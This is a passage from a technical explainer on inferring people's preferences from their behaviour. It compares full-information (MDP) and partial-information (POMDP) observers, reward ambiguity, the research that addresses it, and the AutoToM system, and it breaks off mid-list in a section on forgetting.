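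The economist Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that many combinations of preferences and expectations can fit the same choices, so choice data alone are a weak basis for inferring either. For example, a student who leaves school early may not care much about income, or may think that staying on would hardly raise it. Manski's argument doesn't establish how wide the range of combinations is in a given case, because that depends on what else the observer assumes.

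### Counting the unknowns

In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of facts that behaviour supplies. The person in their comparison sees the current state, but the observer doesn't know what the person expects to follow from each action. The unknowns then number

$$1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|.$$

These are the discount factor, the rewards and the transition probabilities in the person's head. Behaviour supplies only $|S|(|A|-1)$ choice probabilities, because the probabilities in each state have to add up to one. With 10 states and 5 actions, that makes 541 unknowns and 40 facts. (The transition probabilities also have to add up to one, so only 491 of the unknowns can vary freely, which hardly helps.)

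Assuming rational expectations removes most of the unknowns, because the observer can then estimate all 500 transition probabilities from data. If the observer also assumes a discount factor, only the 40 rewards remain unknown, and the 40 choice probabilities determine them uniquely.

This count also assumes that the observer already knows the reward for one benchmark action in every state. In Lee, Sudhir and Wang's study of serial fiction, the benchmark was to stop reading, and they assumed its reward was zero. Rawat and Rust warn that the fit doesn't reveal a wrong benchmark reward. The model still reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but its rewards are wrong and its predictions about new circumstances may be too.

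A partial-information model adds the starting belief and the observation function to the unknowns. It also adds facts from which to infer the unknowns, since the person's choices now vary with what they have seen as well as where they are. Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of facts therefore can't settle whether a particular POMDP has one solution.

### Rewards that cancel out

An observer who knows exactly what a person believes still can't recover all of their rewards without a benchmark. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 rewards and 40 choice probabilities, which leaves 10 numbers free, one for each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out every reward function that fits a given pattern of behaviour. For someone who follows the soft Bellman equation, they are

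$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,v(s'),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$. The function $v$ can be anything. Each choice of $v$ gives a different reward function that reproduces the behaviour exactly, and $v(s)$ is then the value the person places on being in state $s$.

Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the least informative answer. The reward for each action is then the logarithm of how often the person takes it, scaled by $1/\alpha$. Under this reward, the person likes doing whatever they do and gives no thought to the future.

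Moving from one $v$ to another adds a bonus that works like a refundable deposit, and researchers call this reward shaping. Suppose a commuter can turn left through a park or right along a road. Both routes have two legs, each leg costs 1, and $\alpha = 1$, so the commuter turns left half the time. An observer's fitted reward function might add 3 for turning left and take 3 away for leaving the park. The left-hand route then scores 2 and −4 instead of −1 and −1. Its total is still −2, so the fitted function also predicts a left turn half the time. (This ignores discounting.)

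Now the council closes the park and diverts the left turn onto the road. The real commuter still has no reason to prefer either turn. But the fitted reward function assigns 3 to turning left and no longer subtracts it, so it predicts a left turn 95% of the time.

The prediction fails because the observer attached the bonus to the turn. If the bonus had depended on arriving in the park, it would have disappeared when the park closed. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that bonuses tied to the states a person moves between leave the best policies unchanged in every environment. But if an observer uses the old transition probabilities to average such a bonus into a reward for each action, the best policies are guaranteed to stay the same only while those probabilities hold.

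Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the transition function. But their formula gives a reward function for any transition function, including one that the person mistakenly believes. So whatever someone believes about the effects of their actions, some reward function will fit their behaviour exactly. The trade-off in the café example therefore also applies to whole sequential problems.

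### Simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this doesn't work for inferring preferences from behaviour. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly and has to find the right pair of reward function and planner.

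Their first result is that any reward function can fit any behaviour, because some planner always connects the two. Three absurd pairs fit everyone:

- a planner that ignores rewards and simply does what the person does, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

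Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Given the right pair, a short piece of code can run its planner on its reward function to get the person's behaviour, and a few more lines can package that behaviour as one of the absurd pairs. The absurd pairs are therefore never much more complex than the right one, and Mindermann and Armstrong argue that they are probably simpler.

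Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner reverse it back takes very little code. The theory that someone loves coffee and pursues it sensibly is therefore about as simple as the theory that they hate coffee and always pursue what they hate.

If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, a machine acting on the person's behalf could serve them badly whatever it does, because some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the machine's shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

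The argument about simplicity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right planner-reward pair has the shortest description, and no agreed definition of a "reasonable" language rules this out. The theorem also doesn't establish how much an observer has to assume to avoid this problem. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude only that some assumptions about the planner or the reward must come from outside the data.

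Both the MDP and the POMDP models make such assumptions. Softmax choice rules out people who pursue what they hate, and Bayes' rule rules out most strange ways of forming beliefs. An observer who accepts these assumptions has fixed most of the planner, and the main part left to infer is what the person knows.

### What each model does with the ambiguity

The full-information model gives one answer because it sets the person's belief equal to the truth. If the café is open, the observer fixes the person's belief that it is open at 1 and concludes that a coffee is worth 3.2. With enough trips the margin of error becomes tiny, but it doesn't include any doubt about the belief. If the person's belief was really 0.5, the estimate is half the right value.

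The partial-information model treats the belief as unknown, so the observer can see that many pairs of belief and preference fit the data. A fitting program will usually still report a single best pair, but which of the equally good pairs it reports depends on the prior or on where the search started. Suppose one observer starts out fairly sure that people are 80% confident, and another that they are 50% confident. From the same data, the first will estimate the coffee's value at about 4 and the second at about 6.4, and observing more trips won't bring their estimates together.

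An observer can check for this problem by fixing the belief at several values and refitting the reward each time. If the fitted reward changes a lot but the likelihood barely changes, the data don't separate beliefs from preferences.

Behaviour does help identify preferences when the observer knows what the person believes, for example after the person has read the sign at the closed café. Each remedy below supplies missing information, such as the belief, the reward or a second set of circumstances.

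### Ways to separate beliefs from preferences

#### Asking people what they believe

The most direct remedy, which Manski recommends, is to ask people what they expect. Since the early 1990s, economists have increasingly used surveys to ask people for the percentage chance of events in their own lives, such as losing their job in the next year. Researchers can then use the answers instead of assuming what people expect.

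If the person in the café example says there is a 50% chance that the café is open, the observer can divide 3.2 by 0.5 and get 6.4. But any error in the stated chance makes this result wrong too. If the person really thinks the chance is 60% and rounds it to "fifty-fifty", the correct figure is 5.3.

What people say can also differ from what guides their actions. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) reports an experiment in which college players said where they were aiming. The researchers estimated how accurately each player could serve, and used an MDP to work out the best place for that player to aim. The stated targets were more aggressive than the best ones, but the centre of each player's actual serves tended to be further inside the court and much closer to the best target. An observer who relied on the players' words would have overestimated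 their mistakes. (The players were reporting targets and not probabilities, so the experiment is only an indirect warning about surveys of beliefs.)

#### Starting from a known reward

If the reward is known, an observer can infer beliefs from choices. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) does this for professional tennis servers, who can aim to the receiver's left, right or body. The relevant beliefs are how likely each kind of serve is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the point if it does.

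Anderson and colleagues estimated the real chances from records of professional matches and computed each server's best strategy. Against Novak Djokovic, Rafael Nadal won 71% of the games in which he served, and the best strategy would have raised this to 91.5%. Small improvements on each point add up quickly in tennis. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games.

To find out why servers fell short, they fitted three models, in which the server tries to win the current serve, the current point or the whole game. Each model implies different beliefs, even though the reward is winning in all three. If the servers were planning for the whole game, their choices would imply that they were too pessimistic about their chances. They could nearly always reject this model statistically. The current-point model usually fitted best, and it implied that the servers chose nearly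 optimally given their beliefs, but that those beliefs were wrong.

Knowing the goal therefore narrows the problem, but the observer still has to work out how far ahead the person plans. The result also depends on whether the model includes "muscle memory", which lets a serve's success depend on the directions of the previous two first serves. Anderson and colleagues found unequal chances of winning a point in nine of ten pairings with muscle memory, but in only two without it. The figure for Nadal also assumes that Djokovic wouldn't notice the new strategy and adapt to it.

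#### Watching someone in several environments

Closing the park would help an observer tell real rewards from deposits. If the commuter still turns left half the time, the reward function that predicted 95% is wrong.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an observer knows how someone behaves in two environments with the same rewards but different transitions or discount factors. If the environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits both, apart from a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect behaviour. With 10 states and 5 actions, the test of whether they differ enough involves 50 equations in 20 unknowns, so most pairs should pass unless the actions have very similar effects.

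They tested this on a simulated problem of that size. When they fitted the behaviour of one agent with a discount factor of 0.95, they matched it almost perfectly but got the rewards wrong. When they added the behaviour of a second agent with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the rewards up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

An observer may not need the complete reward function to predict behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that observing behaviour in sufficiently varied environments can be enough to predict it in a new one, even if some ambiguity about the rewards remains.

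These results remove the ambiguity caused by reward shaping. They don't solve the problem of false beliefs, because they require the observer to know what the person expects in each environment. A commuter who hasn't heard that the park is closed still plans as if it were open. The observer can still sometimes detect a problem, because the theorem allows that no reward function may fit both environments. If that happens with good data, at least one of the observer's assumptions is wrong, and the assumption about what the person knows is an obvious one to check.

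Mindermann and Armstrong say that more environments needn't solve their problem, because a planner that ignores rewards and copies the person can fit the person's behaviour in any number of environments. This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' result, which assumes that the planner is known and so rules out such a planner.

#### Changing only the information

An experimenter can also change what people know without changing anything else. Suppose the effort of walking to the café subtracts 3 from the value of the trip. The trip is then worth 0.2 on average to both the person who believes the café is open with probability 0.8 and the one who believes it with probability 0.5. With $\alpha = 2$, each sets out 60% of the time. The experimenter then tells them, truthfully, that the café is open. The trip is now worth 1 to the first person, who sets out 88% of the time, and 3.4 to the second,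 who almost always goes.

The same method would work for the toll road that drivers used for 30% of trips. If 40% of drivers had never heard of the road and the others used it half the time, telling everyone about it should raise its share to about 50%, provided the two groups have similar tastes. If everyone already knew about the road and disliked the toll, the share should stay at 30%. Telling a randomly chosen group of drivers and comparing them with the rest would separate the effect of the information from the effects of other changes at the same time.

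For the drug, the experimenter would need two messages. Evidence that the drug doesn't work should stop the person who thought it worked from taking it, and a clear label should stop the person who picked up the wrong pill. Someone who likes the side effects should keep taking it after both messages. But people may not believe a message, and a message may change what they want as well as what they believe. For example, a text saying that the café is open may also remind someone that they would like a coffee.

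### When uncertainty helps

A person's uncertainty can make their preferences harder to infer, as discussed above, but Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that it can also make them easier to infer.

They study single yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a doctor in an emergency room should treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor sees symptoms and test results $x$, which imply a probability $q(x)$ that the patient is having one. Treating a healthy patient costs $c$, and failing to treat a sick one costs $1-c$. A doctor who minimises the expected cost treats the patient whenever

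$$q(x) \ge c.$$

The observer wants to learn $c$. A doctor with $c = 0.1$ regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and so treats anyone whose risk is at least 10%.

If every case is clear, $q(x)$ is always 0 or 1, so doctors with $c = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$ make the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited data. The same difficulty arose with the coffee lover who knew that the café was shut.

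Uncertain cases reveal where the doctor draws the line. To estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to observe

$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases are near the doctor's threshold. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $p_c$ is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to get within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor in the hardest cases.

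An error of 0.05 is quite large for this doctor, because the ratio between the two costs could then be anywhere from about 6 to 19. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 369 decisions and narrows the range to between 8 and 10.

The result also covers some doctors who don't use all the information, such as a rushed doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which measurements the doctor uses, the same formula applies, with the probability adjusted to those measurements. If the observer has to work out which ones the doctor uses, the number of decisions needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$, and the proof needs an extra technical assumption.

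This is consistent with the trade-off between beliefs and rewards, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor and the observer both know the true probabilities. The observer can compute $q(x)$ for every patient, so it doesn't have to infer the doctor's belief. They acknowledge that observers rarely know the true probabilities in practice, though observers can try to estimate them from data.

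The trade-off returns as soon as the doctor's beliefs are wrong. Suppose the doctor with $c = 0.1$ thinks every low-risk patient is twice as likely to be having a heart attack as they are. This doctor will treat anyone whose true risk is at least 5%. The observer will conclude that $c$ is 0.05 and that the doctor regards a missed heart attack as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the true figure is nine. Seeing more of the doctor's decisions will only make the observer more confident in these wrong values.

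The claim that an observer can learn nothing from clear cases also assumes that the doctor never makes random mistakes. Under softmax choice, worse mistakes are rarer than minor ones, so the observer could learn something about $c$ from how often the doctor makes each of the two kinds of mistake in clear cases. But it might take a long time to see enough mistakes.

Laidlaw and Russell suggest using their method to check whether a doctor applies the same standard to patients with and without insurance. The observer would estimate $c$ separately for each group and compare the results. A difference could mean that the doctor cares less about one group or misjudges that group's risk. Asking the doctor to estimate each patient's risk before deciding would help to distinguish these two explanations.

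## Deciding which model to use

Surveys and experiments take time, and an observer often has to choose a model using only an existing record. Four checks can guide the choice. It makes sense to do them in the order below, because the early ones take little effort and can make the later ones unnecessary.

### Check 1: what could the person see?

The observer lists every fact that affects which choice is best, and asks whether the person could have known it when choosing. The observer can work out much of this from a record of where the person stood. In the food-truck experiment, Baker and colleagues calculated the area the student could see at each step, and allowed a small chance that the student would overlook something in plain view.

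Often a person can see only some of the facts. The student always knows their own location but not which trucks have come to campus. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) therefore splits the state in two and gives the student beliefs only about the trucks. This also saves computing time, because each yes-or-no fact the observer can treat as visible halves the number of states the belief has to cover.

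The observer can leave out a hidden fact if knowing it wouldn't change what the person does. A commuter may not know whether a café on the way to work is open, but that doesn't affect their choice of road if they never stop for coffee. (This takes some knowledge of the person's tastes, so it is safer to keep a doubtful fact in.)

An MDP is a reasonable choice if no important fact was hidden from the person and they have had enough practice to know the odds. If an important fact was hidden, the observer should check whether it made a difference.

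### Check 2: does it matter what the person saw earlier?

An MDP agent can ignore the past without doing any worse (*Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, 2026), whereas a POMDP agent acts on a belief built from past observations. So the observer can compare what the person did on occasions when the state was the same but the person had seen different things beforehand.

Suppose an electronic sign sometimes warns of a queue on a bridge when there is none. On days when the bridge is clear, 30 out of 100 drivers take it after a false warning, and 60 out of 100 take it when the sign is blank. The gap is about 4.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A driver who knew the bridge was clear would have had no reason to respond to the sign.

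Differences like this can have other causes. Someone who has just left one bookshop is more likely than most people to enter the next, probably because they like books. In tennis, a server's choice may depend on earlier serves because of muscle memory. The sign is better evidence because its faults are unrelated to the drivers' tastes, and because the drivers respond in the direction the message would suggest.

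Finding no difference in behaviour is weaker evidence, because someone who wrongly believes every Sunday that the library is open will behave the same way each time and so look fully informed on this check.

The check also requires a record of what each person saw before choosing. Steinhardt and Evans point out that short snapshots of many people are much more common than long records of the same people. If the share of drivers using the bridge falls by 2 percentage points, snapshots can't show whether 2% of drivers stopped using it, or 6% stopped and another 4% started.

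### Check 3: which model predicts better?

A POMDP can always fit the recorded choices at least as well as the corresponding MDP, because it includes the MDP as the case in which the person's belief is certain and correct. A fair comparison has to penalise the POMDP for its extra flexibility.

One method is to fit both models to part of the data and see which gives a higher probability to the rest. Holding out whole days or whole groups of people is better than holding out random choices. If the same broken sign misled people throughout the data, an MDP that attributes their choices to a preference they don't have will fit both parts well.

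Another method is to compare marginal likelihoods. The observer averages the probability of the data over all the values the unknowns might have, instead of using only the values that fit best. Suppose the person in the café example stays at home. The full-information model gives this a probability of 0.5, averaged over its two hypotheses. The partial-information model can match that figure if the observer picks the best-fitting belief, which is that the café is certainly shut. But if every belief from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the average is only 0.19, because most of those beliefs would have sent a coffee lover out of the door. The comparison then favours full information by 2.6 to 1. (When the person sets out and turns back, the same calculation favours partial information by 3.6 to 1, compared with 4.6 to 1 for an observer who knew that the belief was 0.8.)

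For large data sets, a common shortcut is the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$ from a model's log-likelihood for each of its parameters, where $n$ is the number of observations. Chang and colleagues' POMDP of bus engines has 11 parameters and their MDP has 5. With 10,000 observations, the six extra parameters would lower the POMDP's score by about 28. On the real data, its log-likelihood was 676 higher than the MDP's, but that difference includes its better predictions of mileage. To find out whether Zurcher was acting on a belief about the engines, an observer should compare how well the models predict his decisions alone.

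The result can also depend on how much random error the observer allows, since allowing more error penalises a bad model less for choices it fails to predict. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026) compares several models of how consumers learn from one choice to the next. It gives every model the same history that the participants had seen and computes each model's log-likelihood at 20 noise levels. An observer choosing between an MDP and a POMDP can do the same, then compare the two models, each at its own best noise level.

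### When a wrong reward predicts well

Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of their actions correctly. An observer who understands the goal could predict all of them, but even a small error about how the task leads to the goal could lower this observer's accuracy below 99%.

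Log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes more heavily than a count of correct predictions does, but it can still favour the wrong theory. Suppose the mistaken observer gives a probability of 99% to another day of boring work, every day. Their total log-likelihood is −5.6, and most of the loss comes from day 100, when the prediction fails. An observer who has identified the goal correctly and gives each day's action a probability of 95% does better, at −5.1. At 94%, this observer would score −6.2, which is worse than the mistaken observer. Their probability could fall to 94% just because they expect the person to take an occasional day off.

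The same can happen when an observer compares a POMDP with an MDP. If the observer correctly assumes that people read a notice board to find out which shop is open, but poorly models what they learn from it, an MDP that wrongly assumes people like the board itself may predict their behaviour better.

One objection is that real behaviour contains much more detail than a list of days worked. The way someone studies for an exam, for example, usually shows that they are trying to pass it, so a model that includes the exam should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but give a counterexample from language research. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet models built on trees predicted the next word less well than simpler models that used only the words before it. A model with a more realistic mechanism can therefore predict less accurately, but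 the example doesn't show how often this happens when an observer is inferring preferences.

Even a POMDP that predicts well can contain the wrong probabilities. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) reports experiments in which the EM algorithm, given a record of actions and observations, consistently learned POMDPs that predicted future observations correctly but had the wrong transition and observation probabilities.

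Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, which in their example are those for day 100. When the choice is between an MDP and a POMDP, the most useful observations come just after someone learns something, or once a source of information has become useless. Both models of the notice board predicted that people would read it 67% of the time, so a thousand ordinary days couldn't distinguish them. After shop B closed for good, one predicted 27% and the other 67%. If people read the board only to choose a shop, ten days of observations after the closure would typically favour the right model by more than 20 to 1.

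### Check 4: how far does the reward move?

The data may contain no such moments. The observer should then refit the reward under several assumptions about what people believed, and report the whole range of answers. For the drivers who used the toll road on 30% of trips, the main uncertainty is how many had never heard of it:

| Drivers who don't know about the road | Extra driving that informed drivers accept to avoid the toll | Road's share of trips if the toll is abolished |
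|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 minutes | 58% |
| 20% | 8 minutes | 46% |
| 40% | 3 minutes | 35% |
| 50% | −1 minute | 29% |

Every row fits the 30% exactly. In the last row, the informed drivers would have to enjoy paying tolls. If the observer rules that out, at most 48% of drivers can be unaware of the road. So a modest assumption about the reward can limit what people might have believed, even though the trips alone can't.

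How much the remaining range matters depends on the decision. If a government would abolish the toll only if this raised the road's share above 30%, the first three rows all give the same answer, and the observer may as well use the MDP, which takes less computation. If the threshold is 50%, the rows give different answers. Somebody then has to find out how many drivers know about the road, because a better algorithm for fitting the model won't resolve the difference.

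### What human judges assume

People also choose between these models, usually without noticing, whenever they watch someone and guess what that person wants. The food-truck experiments tested which model is closer to how people make these guesses.

In the main experiment, the judges rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find in the far parking spot, which a building could block from view. The researchers varied which trucks had come, the shape of the building, where the student started and which path they took.

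One study made 78 short animations of a student and compared judges' ratings with the answers of a POMDP observer and a full-information observer. The 2017 paper adds a third method that uses no model of the student's mind. It predicts the ratings from movement cues, such as whether the student walked towards a truck, using weights fitted to the judges' answers.

The 2017 paper's second experiment reversed the task. The judges knew the student's tastes but couldn't see the food carts, and had to infer from the student's path which cart was where. The experiment used 19 paths and six possible arrangements of the carts. Two of the carts might also be closed, so a student could find their favourite and still walk away.

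The table gives the correlation between each method's answers and the judges' average ratings:

| | Desires (2011) | Beliefs (2011) | Desires (2017) | Beliefs (2017) | Cart locations (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 176 |
| POMDP observer | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Observer who assumes full information | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Movement cues | | | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

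The POMDP observer matched the judges more closely than the full-information observer on every question. The gap was widest for beliefs, which was almost inevitable because the full-information observer always assumes that the student expected what was really there. Desires and cart locations are therefore a fairer test.

In the first four columns, the 2017 figures seem to be a new analysis of the 2011 ratings rather than a separate study. Both papers describe 17 volunteers from MIT, six women and eleven men, one of whom misunderstood the instructions. The 2011 analysis used 54 of the animations, because the judges found the ones that stopped halfway confusing. The 2017 analysis used 73 and left out five in which the student took a path that no belief or desire could justify. Those five had produced most of the POMDP observer's largest errors in 2011.

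The animations also vary less than their number suggests, because they fall into only seven types. In one type, for example, the agent walks past the near truck, checks the far spot and comes back. The judges' ratings of desire hardly varied within a type, and the POMDP observer couldn't predict the small differences. The evidence that it predicts desire ratings therefore comes from about seven situations. The movement cues matched the judges' ratings of belief about as well as the POMDP did, although they did much worse on the other questions.

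These experiments are good evidence about how people interpret behaviour, which would help someone designing a robot whose movements people can easily understand. But they don't show that the people being watched are POMDP agents, because a model can match observers' judgements even when those judgements are wrong. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility. They think people probably do plan well when walking to get food, and that observers may then wrongly expect equally good planning in other areas of life.

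### Automating the choice

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, describe a system that chooses a model for each question automatically. It takes a written description of what someone did, with a question about what they want or believe, and uses a language model to estimate the probabilities. It works through these steps:

1. Extract the states, actions and spoken words from the description, and put them in order.
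2. Propose a model with as few mental variables as the question allows, covering only the latest moment.
3. Suggest possible values for each mental variable, discard the unlikely ones, and use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each answer.
4. Score the model. If the score is high enough, give the most probable answer and stop.
5. Otherwise, try adding a goal, a belief, an observation, or a belief about someone else's beliefs. Keep whichever addition raises the score most, and repeat until no addition helps.
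6. If the score is still too low, include the moment before and go back to step 2.

An MDP gains a belief, and so starts to become a POMDP, only if this raises the score. The score is

$$U = -H - \alpha|M|.$$

Here $|M|$ is the number of mental variables in the model, and $H$ is the entropy of the answer, which measures uncertainty. $H$ is 0 when one answer has probability 1, and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.02 (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in softmax choice) and require a score of at least −0.693.

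In one example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The initial model includes her observation and belief but not her next action, and it assigns each answer a probability of 50%. Its score is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, which is too low. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. The probability that she believes the roses are fresh rises to 97%, and the score rises to −0.195.

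The penalty for complexity is small. When there are two possible answers, raising the probability of one from 50% to 60%, or from 90% to 91%, is just enough to offset the penalty for another variable. The threshold is also low, since a model with two mental variables can pass it with an answer that is only about 64% probable.

#### How well it works

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions about what people think and want. Using GPT-4o to estimate the probabilities, AutoToM answered 82% correctly on average, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone. The best general-purpose language model tested, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, got 74%. These models are now old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about what current models can do unaided.

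A version that always used a POMDP was 73% accurate and processed about 31% more text per question. Most of the drop in accuracy came from a test called MuMA-ToM, where accuracy fell from 81% to 51%. Some of its questions ask what one person believes about another's goals, which an ordinary POMDP can't represent, so the full system did better by using a richer model. On two of the other tests, always using a POMDP lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version that always used an MDP, so their results don't show how much accuracy an observer would lose by assuming full information.

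They also compared AutoToM with the human judges in two earlier experiments. When the person being watched could see everything, language models did well without help. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, had a correlation of 0.97 with the judges, compared with 0.93 for AutoToM. In the food-truck scenarios, where the student couldn't see everything, o3-mini's correlation for desires fell to 0.52, while AutoToM's was 0.88. So modelling the person's beliefs made the most difference when the person lacked information.

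Another test used a simulated home in which a helper had to work out what someone was doing, such as setting the table, and help. Compared with having no helper, the task went 28% faster when AutoToM inferred the goal, 7% faster when GPT-4o did, and 6% faster when the helper guessed at random. This is stronger evidence than agreement with judges, because the simulated person had a real goal and the helper helped more by inferring it correctly.

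#### A confident answer can be wrong

AutoToM's score measures how certain the answer is and doesn't directly measure how well the model explains what the person did, so a model can score well even if it explains the behaviour poorly. When the person in the café example sets out, the full-information model gives an 88% probability that they like walking. This model has one mental variable, the person's desire, and scores −0.39. If the observer adds the person's belief, set at 0.8, that the café is open, the probability that they want coffee is 53% and the score is −0.73. The full-information model scores well above the threshold, so AutoToM would accept its answer without trying a model that includes a belief.

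A comparison of likelihoods points the other way. The partial-information model gives setting out an average probability of 0.93, and the full-information model gives it 0.50. The person's reversal does correct the score, because the full-information model then falls to −0.71 and the partial-information model rises to −0.38. But an observer who relied on the score would have been confidently wrong until the person turned back. (A real language model might estimate different probabilities, but the score would reward certainty in the same way.)

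Zhang and colleagues report a mistake made by AutoToM. In the story it was given, a chef named Kofi puts peanut butter in a soup. An apprentice mistakes the peanut butter for a seasoning paste and replaces it with tomato paste. AutoToM assumed that Kofi saw the tomato paste, and so concluded that he believed the soup contained it. It corrected its answer after a user pointed out that this was not clear from the story. No trade-off between certainty and complexity would have caught the error, because the error was about what Kofi could see.

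### Averaging over both models

Instead of choosing one model, an observer can keep both and give more weight to the one that better predicted the behaviour. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. If $M$ stands for a model and $D$ for the data,

$$P(R \mid D) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\,P(R \mid M, D), \qquad P(M \mid D) \propto P(M)\,P(D \mid M).$$

The last factor is the marginal likelihood from check 3, so the penalty for extra freedom is already included.

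In the café example, suppose the observer starts by giving the two models equal probability and, under the partial-information model, treats every belief from 0 to 1 as equally likely. When the person sets out, the probability of the full-information model drops from 50% to 38%, and the probability of coffee, averaged over both models, is 33%. When the person turns back, the probability of the full-information model drops to 22% and the average probability of coffee rises to 78%. The partial-information model alone would have given 86%, so the observer loses little by keeping both models.

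Averaging the MDP and the POMDP still requires fitting the POMDP. The MDP is the special case of a POMDP in which the person knows the truth, so averaging the two with equal weight is the same as fitting one POMDP with a prior that gives a 50% chance to the person knowing the truth and spreads the rest over other beliefs. The inferred preferences still depend on how the observer spreads that remaining 50%.

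Averaging the predictions of two models can hide a disagreement that affects the decision. Suppose the observer thinks there is an even chance that all drivers know about the toll road or that 40% don't. Abolishing the toll would raise the road's share of trips to 58% if all drivers know about it and 35% if some don't, an average of 46%. Telling everyone about the road would leave its share at 30% if they already know and raise it to 50% if some don't, an average of 40%. Abolishing the toll looks better on average, but putting up a sign first would be sensible because the drivers' response would show which explanation is right.

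Averaging doesn't solve the problem of the person with 99 dull days either, because the weights depend on how well each model predicts. The wrong theory scored −5.6 and the slightly inaccurate version of the right one scored −6.2, so the odds favour the wrong theory by about 1.8 to 1. If the observer watches ten people with similar projects, the odds rise to more than 350 to 1, and the average is almost the same as the wrong theory's answer.

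The average also includes only the models that somebody thought of. In their simulation of Alice, who put off a tedious task until the last day, Steinhardt and Evans also tried an observer who allowed that she might keep postponing the work because she gave too much weight to immediate effort. Unlike the observer who assumed that she planned well, this one never became confident that she didn't care about the task. Averaging an MDP with a POMDP wouldn't have had the same effect, because Alice knew all she needed to know about the task from the start.

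## People who fit neither model

Alice's procrastination fits neither model because both make some of the same assumptions about how people think. A standard POMDP agent can be uncertain or wrong about the state of the world, but it remembers everything it has observed, updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and keeps to its plan unless it learns something new. People often forget what they observed, update their beliefs incorrectly, or abandon plans without learning anything new, and each kind of lapse distorts the inferred reward differently.

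### Forgetting

Steinhardt and Evans imagine an algorithm that infers someone's goals from the keys they press on a laptop. If the person keeps forgetting and resetting their passwords, the algorithm may infer that resetting passwords is their goal.

Suppose typing a password takes 1 unit less effort than resetting it (0.2 compared with 1.2). With $\alpha = 2$, a person who remembers the password would reset it on 12% of logins. If they reset it half the time, an observer who assumes perfect memory has to conclude that they enjoy resetting passwords enough to offset the extra unit of effort. An assistant that relied on this conclusion might put the reset page one click away instead of offering the password manager the person needs.

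A POMDP is a poor model of someone who forgets a password. The person chose the password, so they start out certain of it, and Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of 1 while the password stays the same. The observer could suppose that the person thinks passwords change by themselves, which would make their confidence fade. But people forget some strings of characters and not others, so every password would need its own rate of fading. A POMDP agent who expected to lose track of a password would also write it down.

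Zhu, Katt and Kaski model forgetting directly in *More Than Irrational*. Their simulated person applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to a corrupted memory of what happened. Because an old observation can vanish at any time, the person's current belief can't be calculated from just their previous belief and the latest observation. The observer has to recalculate the belief at each step from everything the person still remembers.

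The test used a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the person earns a reward by walking to whichever arm of the T has the same object. At each step, the person forgets each remembered sighting of the object with probability $\theta$.

- With $\theta = 0$, the person looks once and walks straight to the right end.
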